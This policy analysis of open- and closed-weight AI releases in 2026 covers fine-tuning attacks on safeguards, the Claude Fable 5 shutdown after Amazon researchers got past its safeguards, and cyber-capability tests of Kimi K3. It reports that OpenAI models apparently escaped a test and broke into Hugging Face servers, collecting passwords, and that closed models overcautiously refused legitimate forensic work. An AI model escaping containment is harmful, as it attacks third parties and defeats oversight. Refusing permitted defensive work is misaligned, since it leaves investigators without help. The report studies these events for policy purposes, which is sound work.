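Roland and colleagues found that GRAM resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but they used only about half a million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues had used 300 million. Roland and colleagues describe this as a limited attacker and expect partial recovery with more data, even from filtered models. They also measured only how well the model predicts text, and did not test what happens to the modules in post-training, when a developer turns the model into a useful assistant.

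Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary. GRAM has not been used in any production Claude model, and Anthropic is "not sure it ever will be".

### Which harms these methods cover

These methods work best for specialised knowledge that a model can do without. The review by Casper and colleagues makes it possible to match methods to threats. GRAM came later, but it also works by leaving knowledge out, so it probably shares the strengths and gaps of filtering.

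| Threat | Tamper-resistant training | Filtering or removable modules |
|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge of a separate field, such as virology | Holds for a few hundred steps of fine-tuning at best | The strongest case for it |
| The user supplies the missing facts | Some methods help until the user fine-tunes the model | No protection |
| Hacking, which overlaps with ordinary programming | As for virology | Unclear |
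| Abuse, scams and other harms that need no special knowledge | Fine-tuning removes it | Little lasting effect |

Any filter that stopped a model from writing the fake plea from a son that worried the US senators would also remove its ability to write an ordinary family message. The same is true for most everyday misuse of language models. Filtering addresses a few catastrophic risks, mainly in biology and chemistry. That may still be its best use, since being unable to recall a model matters most for those harms.

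Casper and colleagues also cover ways of recognising altered copies of a model from the weights alone. Some statistical tests can tell whether two models were trained independently, which would help a hosting site find versions of a withdrawn model but wouldn't stop anyone from running them.

### The price of getting past a safeguard

O'Brien and colleagues ran each of their 10,000-step attacks in about 17 hours on two processors. The $200 estimate works out at nearly $6 per processor-hour, which is probably a little high. But it is still a lower limit on the cost of breaking the safeguard, because the filtered models were still resistant when the attack stopped and the estimate leaves out the work of collecting the text. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether finding the data would delay anyone. They also doubt that anyone can yet make tampering expensive enough to be a real barrier.

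*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that the price of breaking a safeguard will keep falling. It uses Epoch AI's estimates that computing gets 1.4 times cheaper each year and that better methods cut the amount needed by a factor of three, which together make an attack 4.2 times cheaper each year. To hold for three years against an attacker with $10,000, a safeguard would have to cost about $740,000 to break today ($10,000 × 4.2³), or about $27,000 if only the hardware improves.

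Larger models should cost more to attack, but nobody knows how much more. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of parameters, breaking a 700-billion-parameter model would cost $20,000 today. Three years later it would cost about $7,300 if only hardware improved, and $270 if methods improved as well. The essay suggests that the cost probably rises more slowly than size, because large models need fewer examples to learn something. Roland and colleagues found some evidence for the opposite view. The same small attack recovered less as their models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But the larger models had also been trained on much more data, which made the attack smaller relative to the training, and the experiment did not measure how much a successful attack would cost.

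Nobody would pay more to remove a safeguard than to train an equivalent model without it, and the cost of training is also falling. The essay concludes that safeguards in the weights can at most give other defences time to develop. It adds that a group able to pay for laboratory work on a biological weapon may find a $10,000 computing bill negligible.

That seems right about well-funded groups. It is less convincing about everyone else, because a person who would ask a chatbot a question may well give up if getting the answer takes weeks of collecting papers and fine-tuning a model.

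### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot tried a form of data filtering on a leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 23 October 2026. It planned to publish the full weights by 4 November. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not exceed what freely available models could already do. It also tested a version trained without the cuts, a comparison developers rarely report. The table shows how the models did on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

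| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the earlier model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, also open-weight | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved well over twice as many as K3. Moonshot gave up fewer than 10 of the 57 points that K3.1 Pro would have gained over its predecessor.

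The cuts were enough by the standard of marginal risk, because they kept K3.1 Pro just below DeepSeek's model. Without them, it would have beaten that model and raised the level of hacking ability that anyone can download. A fixed baseline would instead require a comparison with K3, and by that measure Moonshot released a far more capable hacking tool. Both comparisons are accurate, and the choice between them matters more than the 9.5 points.

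The cuts' limited effect isn't surprising. Kimi's announcement describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with far more post-training, much of it in programming. Moonshot could keep attack material out of the new training, but K3 had already learned whatever was in its earlier training. And a model that gets better at understanding and testing complicated software will probably get better at breaking it, even if nobody trains it to. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues could filter from the beginning, and biology is easier to separate from the rest of what a model needs to learn.

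The test also covers only one part of an attack, exploiting a flaw. It does not measure whether a model can find a way through a whole network without being noticed, which gpt-oss had failed to do in simulation even when it did fairly well on separate challenges. The scores also do not show whether the cuts made K3.1 Pro worse at defensive work, such as checking a company's own software for flaws.

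Above all, they don't show whether fine-tuning would restore the missing skill. The uncut version reached 90.5% from the same base model, so someone who repeated that part of the training could presumably recover most of the difference. The cost would depend on how much material Moonshot removed and how quickly the model relearns it. K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, which makes any fine-tuning expensive, but a company or a government could afford it. To find out whether fine-tuning restores the skill, Moonshot or somebody else would have to train the model for harm before an attacker does, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

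## June and July 2026: A closed model withdrawn and an open one released

Moonshot developed K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3, whose weights it had published on 27 July 2026. About six weeks before that release, Anthropic had switched off its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within hours of a US government order. Both cases raised the question of how much the models would help a hacker, but the developers and governments had very different ways to respond.

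| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| 12 June | The US government restricts both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 13 June | Z.ai launches GLM-5.2 for paying subscribers |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2's weights |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
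| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 as a hosted service |
| 23 July | British and American testers publish an assessment of K3 |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes K3's weights |

### How Fable 5 went offline and came back

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Fable 5 the strongest safeguards it had ever used. Mythos 5 has fewer, and only members of Project Glasswing, a programme for vetted organisations, could use it to find and fix security flaws. A source close to the company said the government knew about the launch in advance and did not object.

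Then researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got past some of Fable's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon reported the findings to the administration on the night of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies also called officials. Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said that at 1 pm the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm, and by about 10 pm users had lost access to Fable.

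The order used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, to bar foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Some customers had built Fable into their own software, and *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to find every such connection.

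The two sides described Amazon's discovery very differently. Anthropic said the technique got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out both accounts and calls the facts murky. The order did little to clarify them. It cited a rule about military-intelligence uses without explaining which uses the models made possible, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

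Anthropic fixed the problem with a new classifier, a small AI model that filters requests. When it blocks a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that the classifier stopped Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. It also said that researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had tried both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

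A 1% failure rate would be a weak defence if people could retry freely, because someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. But every attempt would pass through Anthropic's servers, where the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic also said that what little still got through was not detailed enough to help an attacker.

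On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, and four days later it lifted all the controls on the models. It is unclear how much of the delay was spent building the classifier and how much negotiating. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research.

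### What the testers found in Kimi K3

K3 was, in practice, a closed model for its first eleven days. *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (Axios, 2026) reported that Moonshot launched it on 16 July as a hosted service and promised the weights for 27 July. Moonshot met that date, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found the 1.56-terabyte file on Hugging Face that day, with seven companies already offering the model.

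The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI had published their joint tests four days earlier in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and is scored on how far it gets. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

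The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table also includes the closed models' ExploitBench score and notes that GLM-5.2 achieved no code execution on that benchmark. Both results come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading closed models |
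|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Full network attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | Not reported | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 was therefore better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, but well behind the best closed models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack.

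AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one. The testers gave K3 initial access, nobody was defending the network, setting off an alarm had no consequences, and the designers had made sure there was a route through it. From the one complete attack, the agencies concluded only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems when someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate, since one success in ten is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

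AISI and CAISI tested the American models without the outer safeguards that the public versions have, to measure the most the models could do. The table therefore exaggerates K3's disadvantage for an ordinary criminal, who may get more help from a weaker model that complies than from a stronger one that refuses.

Within about three months, further training had turned K3 into K3.1 Pro, which did far better on Moonshot's own hacking test. Anyone with K3's weights, enough computing power and suitable data could attempt something similar, and an assessment of K3 as Moonshot first served it can't show how capable the resulting model would be.

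The Decoder suggests that K3 was weak at hacking because Moonshot had trained it on Claude's answers. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little about hacking. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The test results fit The Decoder's explanation, but they would look the same if Moonshot had spent less effort on hacking. If the accusation is true, withdrawing Fable could not have removed what Moonshot had already copied from it.

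### What each side could still do

The difference between the two cases came from where the weights were.

| Response | Fable 5 | Kimi K3, 16 to 26 July | Kimi K3, from 27 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer adds a filter | Covers every user; Anthropic did this | Would have covered every user | Covers only Moonshot's own service |
| Developer watches for misuse and bans users | Possible for every user | Possible for every user | Possible only on Moonshot's own service |
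| Developer withdraws the model | Anthropic did this within five hours of the order | Possible | Impossible; other people's copies keep working |
| Developer delays or cancels publication of the weights | Anthropic had no plan to publish | Possible | Too late |
| Government orders the developer to stop | The US did this in effect | China could have done so | Would stop Moonshot but not other hosts |
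| Government orders other hosts to stop | Possible for cloud companies reselling Fable | No other hosts | Possible for hosts in that country |

The best time to act on the assessment was the four days between its publication and the release of the weights. Moonshot could still have added a filter to K3 for every user, or kept the weights private while it trained K3 to refuse more reliably. But fine-tuning could have removed those refusals after release, so only withholding the weights would have kept K3's hacking ability under Moonshot's control.

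Even before 27 July, the US government had much less power over Moonshot than over Anthropic, because it could threaten a Beijing company but not give it orders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over the alleged distillation. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which limits what American companies may export to them. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A listing can make it harder for a Chinese developer to build its next model, but it doesn't affect weights people have already downloaded.

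Governments can still influence how people use an open-weight model as large as K3. Holding the model's 1.56 terabytes takes about twenty 80-gigabyte processors, so most people will use it through a hosting company, and a government can regulate the hosts in its own territory. Moonshot also has some influence over hosts, because its licence requires a hosting business to sign a separate agreement if the business and its affiliates earn more than $20 million a year. Pressure on hosts could make K3 much less convenient to use, though a well-funded group could still run a private copy.

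A ban on using Chinese models would reach further, though criminals would presumably ignore it. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3, WAICO and the Hugging* (2026) argues that in Britain a ban would most hurt firms that can't afford the largest American labs' fees. It cites an estimate from the investment firm a16z that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

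American law has a similar gap once a model's weights are published. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. Chatting with a model on Anthropic's servers is a much less obvious "export", since the weights stay on those servers. But the export rules exempt software that is already widely disseminated. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic might plausibly have used this exemption for Fable. The exemption would seem to fit published weights even better. If an American company planned to publish a dangerous model, the government would therefore have its best legal chance to intervene before the release.

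Comparing Fable and K3 shows these differences in control, but not which approach led to less harm. These events don't show whether the shutdown prevented an attack, or how many attacks K3 has helped with since July. The models also differed in ability, and their developers answered to different governments. Moonshot never tried to withdraw K3, so the evidence that such an attempt would fail comes from earlier cases such as WizardLM-2.

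### The case against recall

Fable is also the best example so far of how recall can go wrong. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the ability Amazon had uncovered was widely available. When Anthropic later tested this, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Fable had found. All eight models tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack.

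This is an argument from marginal risk, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in making it, but the argument had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed disproportionate. If she and Anthropic were right, the shutdown did little to hinder attackers.

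Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying. The company thinks perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible, so a rule that any narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would stop nearly every new model. This is a good reason to raise the standard for recall, but not to give up the power. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law. After the shutdown, the company started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to discover.

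K3 was more willing than Fable to help with hacking, since testers needed no jailbreak to get it to attempt attacks. The US government could shut Fable down because Anthropic had kept control of it, but had no comparable power over K3. A company could reasonably conclude that staying closed exposes it to government orders that its open-weight competitors can avoid. The government answered that ability mattered more than jailbreaks. An official told Axios that no other model passed the bar Mythos had set, and K3's test results fit that view, since it never achieved code execution.

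Security professionals protested that the order had taken "the best models away from defenders". Their open letter, organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, had over 40 signatures by 14 June, and two days later Fortune (2026) counted more than 125, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's. The signatories argued that security teams need the latest models to find flaws before attackers do. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos added that open Chinese models were not far behind Fable at analysing flaws, so an American shutdown mainly slowed defenders.

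The letter's two main points are in tension. If other models could do the same work, defenders could use those models too, and losing Fable did them little harm. Fable's safeguards already blocked so much security work that, according to the letter, experts were joking about them on launch day. Mythos 5 was probably the more serious loss. Stamos said that only Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a complete automated attack. The organisations that lost Mythos 5, which Anthropic had vetted for defensive work, were without it for two weeks or more.

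A government can also misuse the power to switch a model off. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some people therefore saw the June order as another punishment. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability.

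None of this proves the motive was political. Amazon's report was real, and other companies had called officials too. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* Mythos, adds that officials were reportedly worried about unauthorised Chinese access. Anthropic had also spent months describing the Mythos models as too dangerous for general release, and the security researcher Peter Girnus remarked that a government will eventually take such claims at face value. But the order came with so little explanation that outsiders couldn't tell whether it was sound or vindictive. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process before the government treats leading models as assets it can switch on and off.

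The threat of a shutdown may affect companies even when the government doesn't act on it. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would now avoid crossing the White House. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, writes that the risk of another shutdown could hinder Anthropic's plans to sell shares.

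Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, used the shutdown to advertise. It opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers on 13 June and said that advanced AI "should not be easily taken back by a few rules", as GMT8 Press reported in translation in *After the ban of the strongest Anthropic model* (2026). It launched the model at 17:21, the same time as Anthropic's order the day before, probably on purpose. Z.ai's shares rose 32.8% on the Monday, according to Chang's *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*. Investors may have been responding to Anthropic's trouble, but GLM-5.2 was also a strong model that cost far less than Claude.

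At launch, though, Z.ai could have withdrawn GLM-5.2 as easily as Anthropic withdrew Fable, because it ran only on a hosted service. That changed on 16 June, when Z.ai published the weights under the MIT licence (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). By the next day nine providers were offering it. Subscribers to Z.ai's own service still depended on Z.ai, and on the Chinese government not interfering. Only people with their own copy, or with a choice of hosts, had the protection the announcement promised.

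Hugging Face benefited from that independence in July, after OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a test and broke into its servers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*, American closed tools refused to analyse the attacker's code, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, which reviewed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The obstacle was overcautious safeguards rather than a withdrawn model, but an investigator with a local copy of GLM-5.2 avoids both problems.

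## July to December 2026: Who releases weights now, and under what rules

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. AISI, the British institute that helped to test K3, gave the models the same tasks, found the closed model that did about as well as each open one, and counted the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face ran on its own machines in July, was the most capable open-weight model at hacking at the time of the study.

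On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated company network that AISI also used for K3, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The gap may widen. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 matched only models from before those jumps. But open models have also improved quickly since then. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored K3.1 Pro at 64% on its index of hacking ability, against 41% for K3, which was three months older.

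AISI also compared costs, using the developers' advertised prices. It calculated the cost per task using only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Open-weight model and its closed match | Cost per task, open | Cost per task, closed | One long network attack, open | One long network attack, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | $6.12 | $15.17 | $46 | $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 | $0.28 | $12.50 | $1.19 | $85 |

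One attempt with Opus 4.5 costs as much as 71 with V4-Pro. Each V4-Pro attempt would be worth less, because V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model weaker than Opus 4.5. On the short tasks, though, V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5 for a fortieth of the price.

### Where the pressure falls

Anthropic's margins improved despite competition from open models, which suggests that customers could not easily replace closed models with open ones at these prices. Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, and *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) gives the main figures from the filing. Revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. In early 2025 Anthropic earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08, even counting the cost of training new models, and its operating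 margin was 8%.

The ratio of revenue to computing costs fell to 1.72 in the third quarter. According to the market-research firm Sacra, Anthropic blamed this mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. Its total computing bill for the quarter was $9.9 billion, which implies revenue of about $17 billion, more than in the whole first half of the year. Anthropic would probably not need to rent extra processors at a premium if it were losing its customers to free models. It might have grown faster without open-weight competition, but nobody can measure that from its accounts.

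Customers complain about Anthropic's prices. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, head of the company Mill, calling the risk that businesses will switch to cheaper models "existential". RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* cites a report that Chinese open-weight models went from 4.5% of business use on OpenRouter in early 2025 to 63% by the summer of 2026. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, so it attracts people who shop around. Its figures don't include businesses that buy directly from Anthropic. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* found that large customers were still paying Anthropic's premium prices despite their complaints.

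Both observations could be true if businesses are moving routine work to cheap models and paying more for the hardest work. That would put pressure on prices for ordinary tasks while the best models stayed profitable. K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Franzen says this is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and about the same as Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet.

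Pressure to release sooner is clearest among open-weight developers. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Mistral and the American start-up Reflection announced scores for their new models in October, and that Meta published the weights of a stronger model before either company had published its own. There is no equally clear case of a closed developer hurrying a release in 2026 because of an open-weight rival.

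Safety spending is even harder to assess, because a total for computing or staff doesn't show how much went to safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. A month later, Anthropic did slow down, delaying a training run by at least six weeks. The filing was therefore a poor guide to the company's actions, at least in the short term.

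Open-weight competitors have affected closed developers' security work. In October Anthropic said it had found industrial-scale attempts to distil Claude. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) lists its countermeasures. Anthropic stopped customers from editing the record of a conversation, which can be used to extract the model's reasoning, and built a system to detect bulk copying. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts and began charging for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing useful. Anthropic estimates that these steps cut the reasoning people could extract by 90% to 99%, though they also reduced sales, took a lot of engineering and caused some disruption to honest users. In early 2025, R1 had led OpenAI to show users more of its models' reasoning, but fear of distillation has since led Anthropic to restrict access to Claude's.

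### Do followers close as they catch up?

Meta is the best test, because it explained its openness at length when it was behind its rivals. It launched Muse Spark as a closed model in the spring of 2026 and, according to RedMonk, described it then as "not suitable for open sourcing". In August it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse, under the permissive Apache licence. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) welcomed the company back. In October Meta made two releases in four days. Its *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced its most capable models, which customers can reach only through its API. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced downloadable weights for a version of Muse Spark.

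Lambert ranks Muse Wonder behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, and about level with the best models from OpenAI and Google. He puts Muse Spark Open behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which had come out months earlier. So Meta sells the model that can compete with the leaders and gives away the weaker one, as Habibi's theory predicts. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, gave security and performance as the reasons for keeping Wonder private. A model good enough to sell is also more likely to be dangerous, so we can't tell from Meta's choice which reason mattered more.

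The Muse licence is stricter than Llama's, which required separate permission only from companies with more than 700 million monthly users. As Lambert summarises it, the Muse licence requires a separate agreement from any company that deploys the model and takes in more than $20 million a month across its whole business. There must be thousands of such firms. Products have to display "Built with Muse", users must accept a list of forbidden uses, and the conditions also cover the model's outputs and models derived from it. Lambert expects many people to ignore these terms and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations.

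Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people would run it without Meta's filters, and reported that the model met its framework's thresholds for release. It released the weights before the full evaluation report, which it promised "soon". In its announcement, Meta doesn't mention a test like OpenAI's, in which the developer removes the model's refusals before testing it. Meta recommends that anyone deploying the model add their own safeguards.

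The model also fits on two desktop computers, which a government would find much harder to notice than the hosting companies it can regulate. Its 816 billion parameters take up about 816 gigabytes at one byte each, and two of Apple's largest Mac Studios have up to 1,024 gigabytes of memory between them. The model uses only 42 billion parameters for each token. Reading those 42 gigabytes at 1.2 terabytes a second would allow about 28 tokens a second if the machines took turns, which is far faster than people read.

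Alibaba, long one of the main publishers of open weights, launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing its weights, according to Bloomberg, and claimed that the model rivalled the American leaders. RedMonk notes that Alibaba had released the weights of the previously closed Qwen 3.8-Max that summer, with a small version under the Apache licence and the largest under a restrictive one.

| Model, autumn 2026 | Weights | Where it stood |
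|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse Wonder | Private | Close to the leaders |
| Alibaba's Qwen4-Max | Private | Close to the leaders, by Alibaba's account |
| Meta's Muse Spark Open | Published | Behind K3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Published | 38 on Artificial Analysis's general index; K3 scored 44 |
| Amazon's Ergo | Published | Passed 65% of Amazon's coding tasks; Opus 5.5 passed 85% |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Published | 55 on the same index, fourth overall |

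(The Next Web reported the release of Mistral's weights in late October, and The Rundown AI reported Amazon's results on 1 December.)

Moonshot is the exception. K3.1 Pro scored higher at launch than Muse Wonder and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but Moonshot still chose to release the weights. It sold access for twelve days before the planned release, and with K3 it had already adopted a licence that requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement. A company can apparently respond to success by tightening its terms instead of withholding the weights, which preserves some revenue but does not let it recall the model.

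Some of these companies profit from openness in ways that don't depend on how good the model is. Nvidia wants people to buy processors, and Zhou reports that it has invested about $800 million in Reflection, which builds open-weight models. Rolfes points out in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that Nvidia can therefore offer powerful models cheaply and push down Anthropic's prices. RedMonk adds that Alibaba and Google use models to attract customers to their cloud services, that IBM sells consulting around its own, and that the Chinese state helps pay for several developers through an $8 billion fund.

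Amazon, the largest cloud company, was sceptical of open models for a while. At its 2025 conference Matt Garman, who runs the cloud business, said of them, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." A year later Amazon released Ergo with open weights. Giving the model away made sense because it was weaker than competitors' models and Amazon had many servers to rent out.

### The July letter and Amodei's reply

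The launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July made these business choices a political issue. RedMonk reports that within a week the US Treasury secretary and the president's science adviser had raised the possibility of sanctions and of a ban on American companies using Chinese models. On 24 July Nvidia and 24 other organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face, responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

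The signatories argued that open weights let small businesses and universities build on advanced models cheaply, create competition among developers, cloud companies and chip companies, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers can't control a model after releasing it, and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they opposed prohibition, arguing that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models, and that outsiders can find faults in an open model that they would never see in a closed one. They also warned that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions", but didn't say when restrictions would be appropriate.

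Google and OpenAI did not sign the letter at first, but joined over the weekend. The later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also lists Amazon and SpaceX, and RedMonk counted 235 signatories by the end of the week. Signing required little of the closed developers, since the letter did not call on them to publish anything. Anthropic did not sign, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* describes the accusations that followed, including from David Sacks, that Anthropic was using safety to protect its business.

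Dario Amodei replied in a statement from Anthropic on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". His greatest fear was an authoritarian government with better AI than America's, a danger that doesn't depend on whether the model is public. His second fear was misuse, and he considered open weights riskier in that respect because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But he argued that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals. He proposed restricting chip sales to China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

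The two sides agreed on more than the quarrel suggested. Amodei accepted the points about access, competition (at least for some uses) and customers' control, and both sides wanted targeted legal measures against improper distillation. But he rejected the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might let someone weaponise a virus quickly, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well.

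The Next Web pointed out that the signatories' July argument against banning open models was much like Anthropic's argument in June that switching off Fable 5 would take a widely available ability away from law-abiding users. The article also gives Anthropic's best answer, that selling access to a model you still control is different from letting anyone copy it forever. The investor Bill Gurley thought Anthropic's position was commercially motivated, and the same suspicion applies to many of the signatories, who sell chips, rent servers or buy AI in bulk.

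Amodei's proposal applies the same rules to open and closed models, but it would restrict open ones more. Suppose a model gives real help with a biological weapon once somebody removes its refusals. The developer of a closed model can add filters and monitoring, test it again and release it. An open-weight developer has no reliable equivalent, so failing the test would mean keeping the weights private. Mandatory testing would in effect ban publishing the weights of the most dangerous models, based on evidence about each one. The signatories' letter doesn't rule that out, since it also asked for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". The signatories and Amodei might disagree about how much harm has to occur first.

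### Defenders and the Hugging Face break-in

An attack on Hugging Face had just tested the signatories' claim about defence. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the attack began with a malicious dataset. Two flaws in the software that automatically processes datasets let it run its own code on a Hugging Face server. An AI agent then took control of the server, collected passwords and moved into several internal systems over a weekend.

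Hugging Face detected the attack partly with a language model that sorts security alerts. The closed models the company tried for the investigation refused because a list of attack commands looks the same whether an attacker or an investigator sends it. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did the work in hours instead of the usual days, and Hugging Face didn't have to send the stolen passwords in the records to another company.

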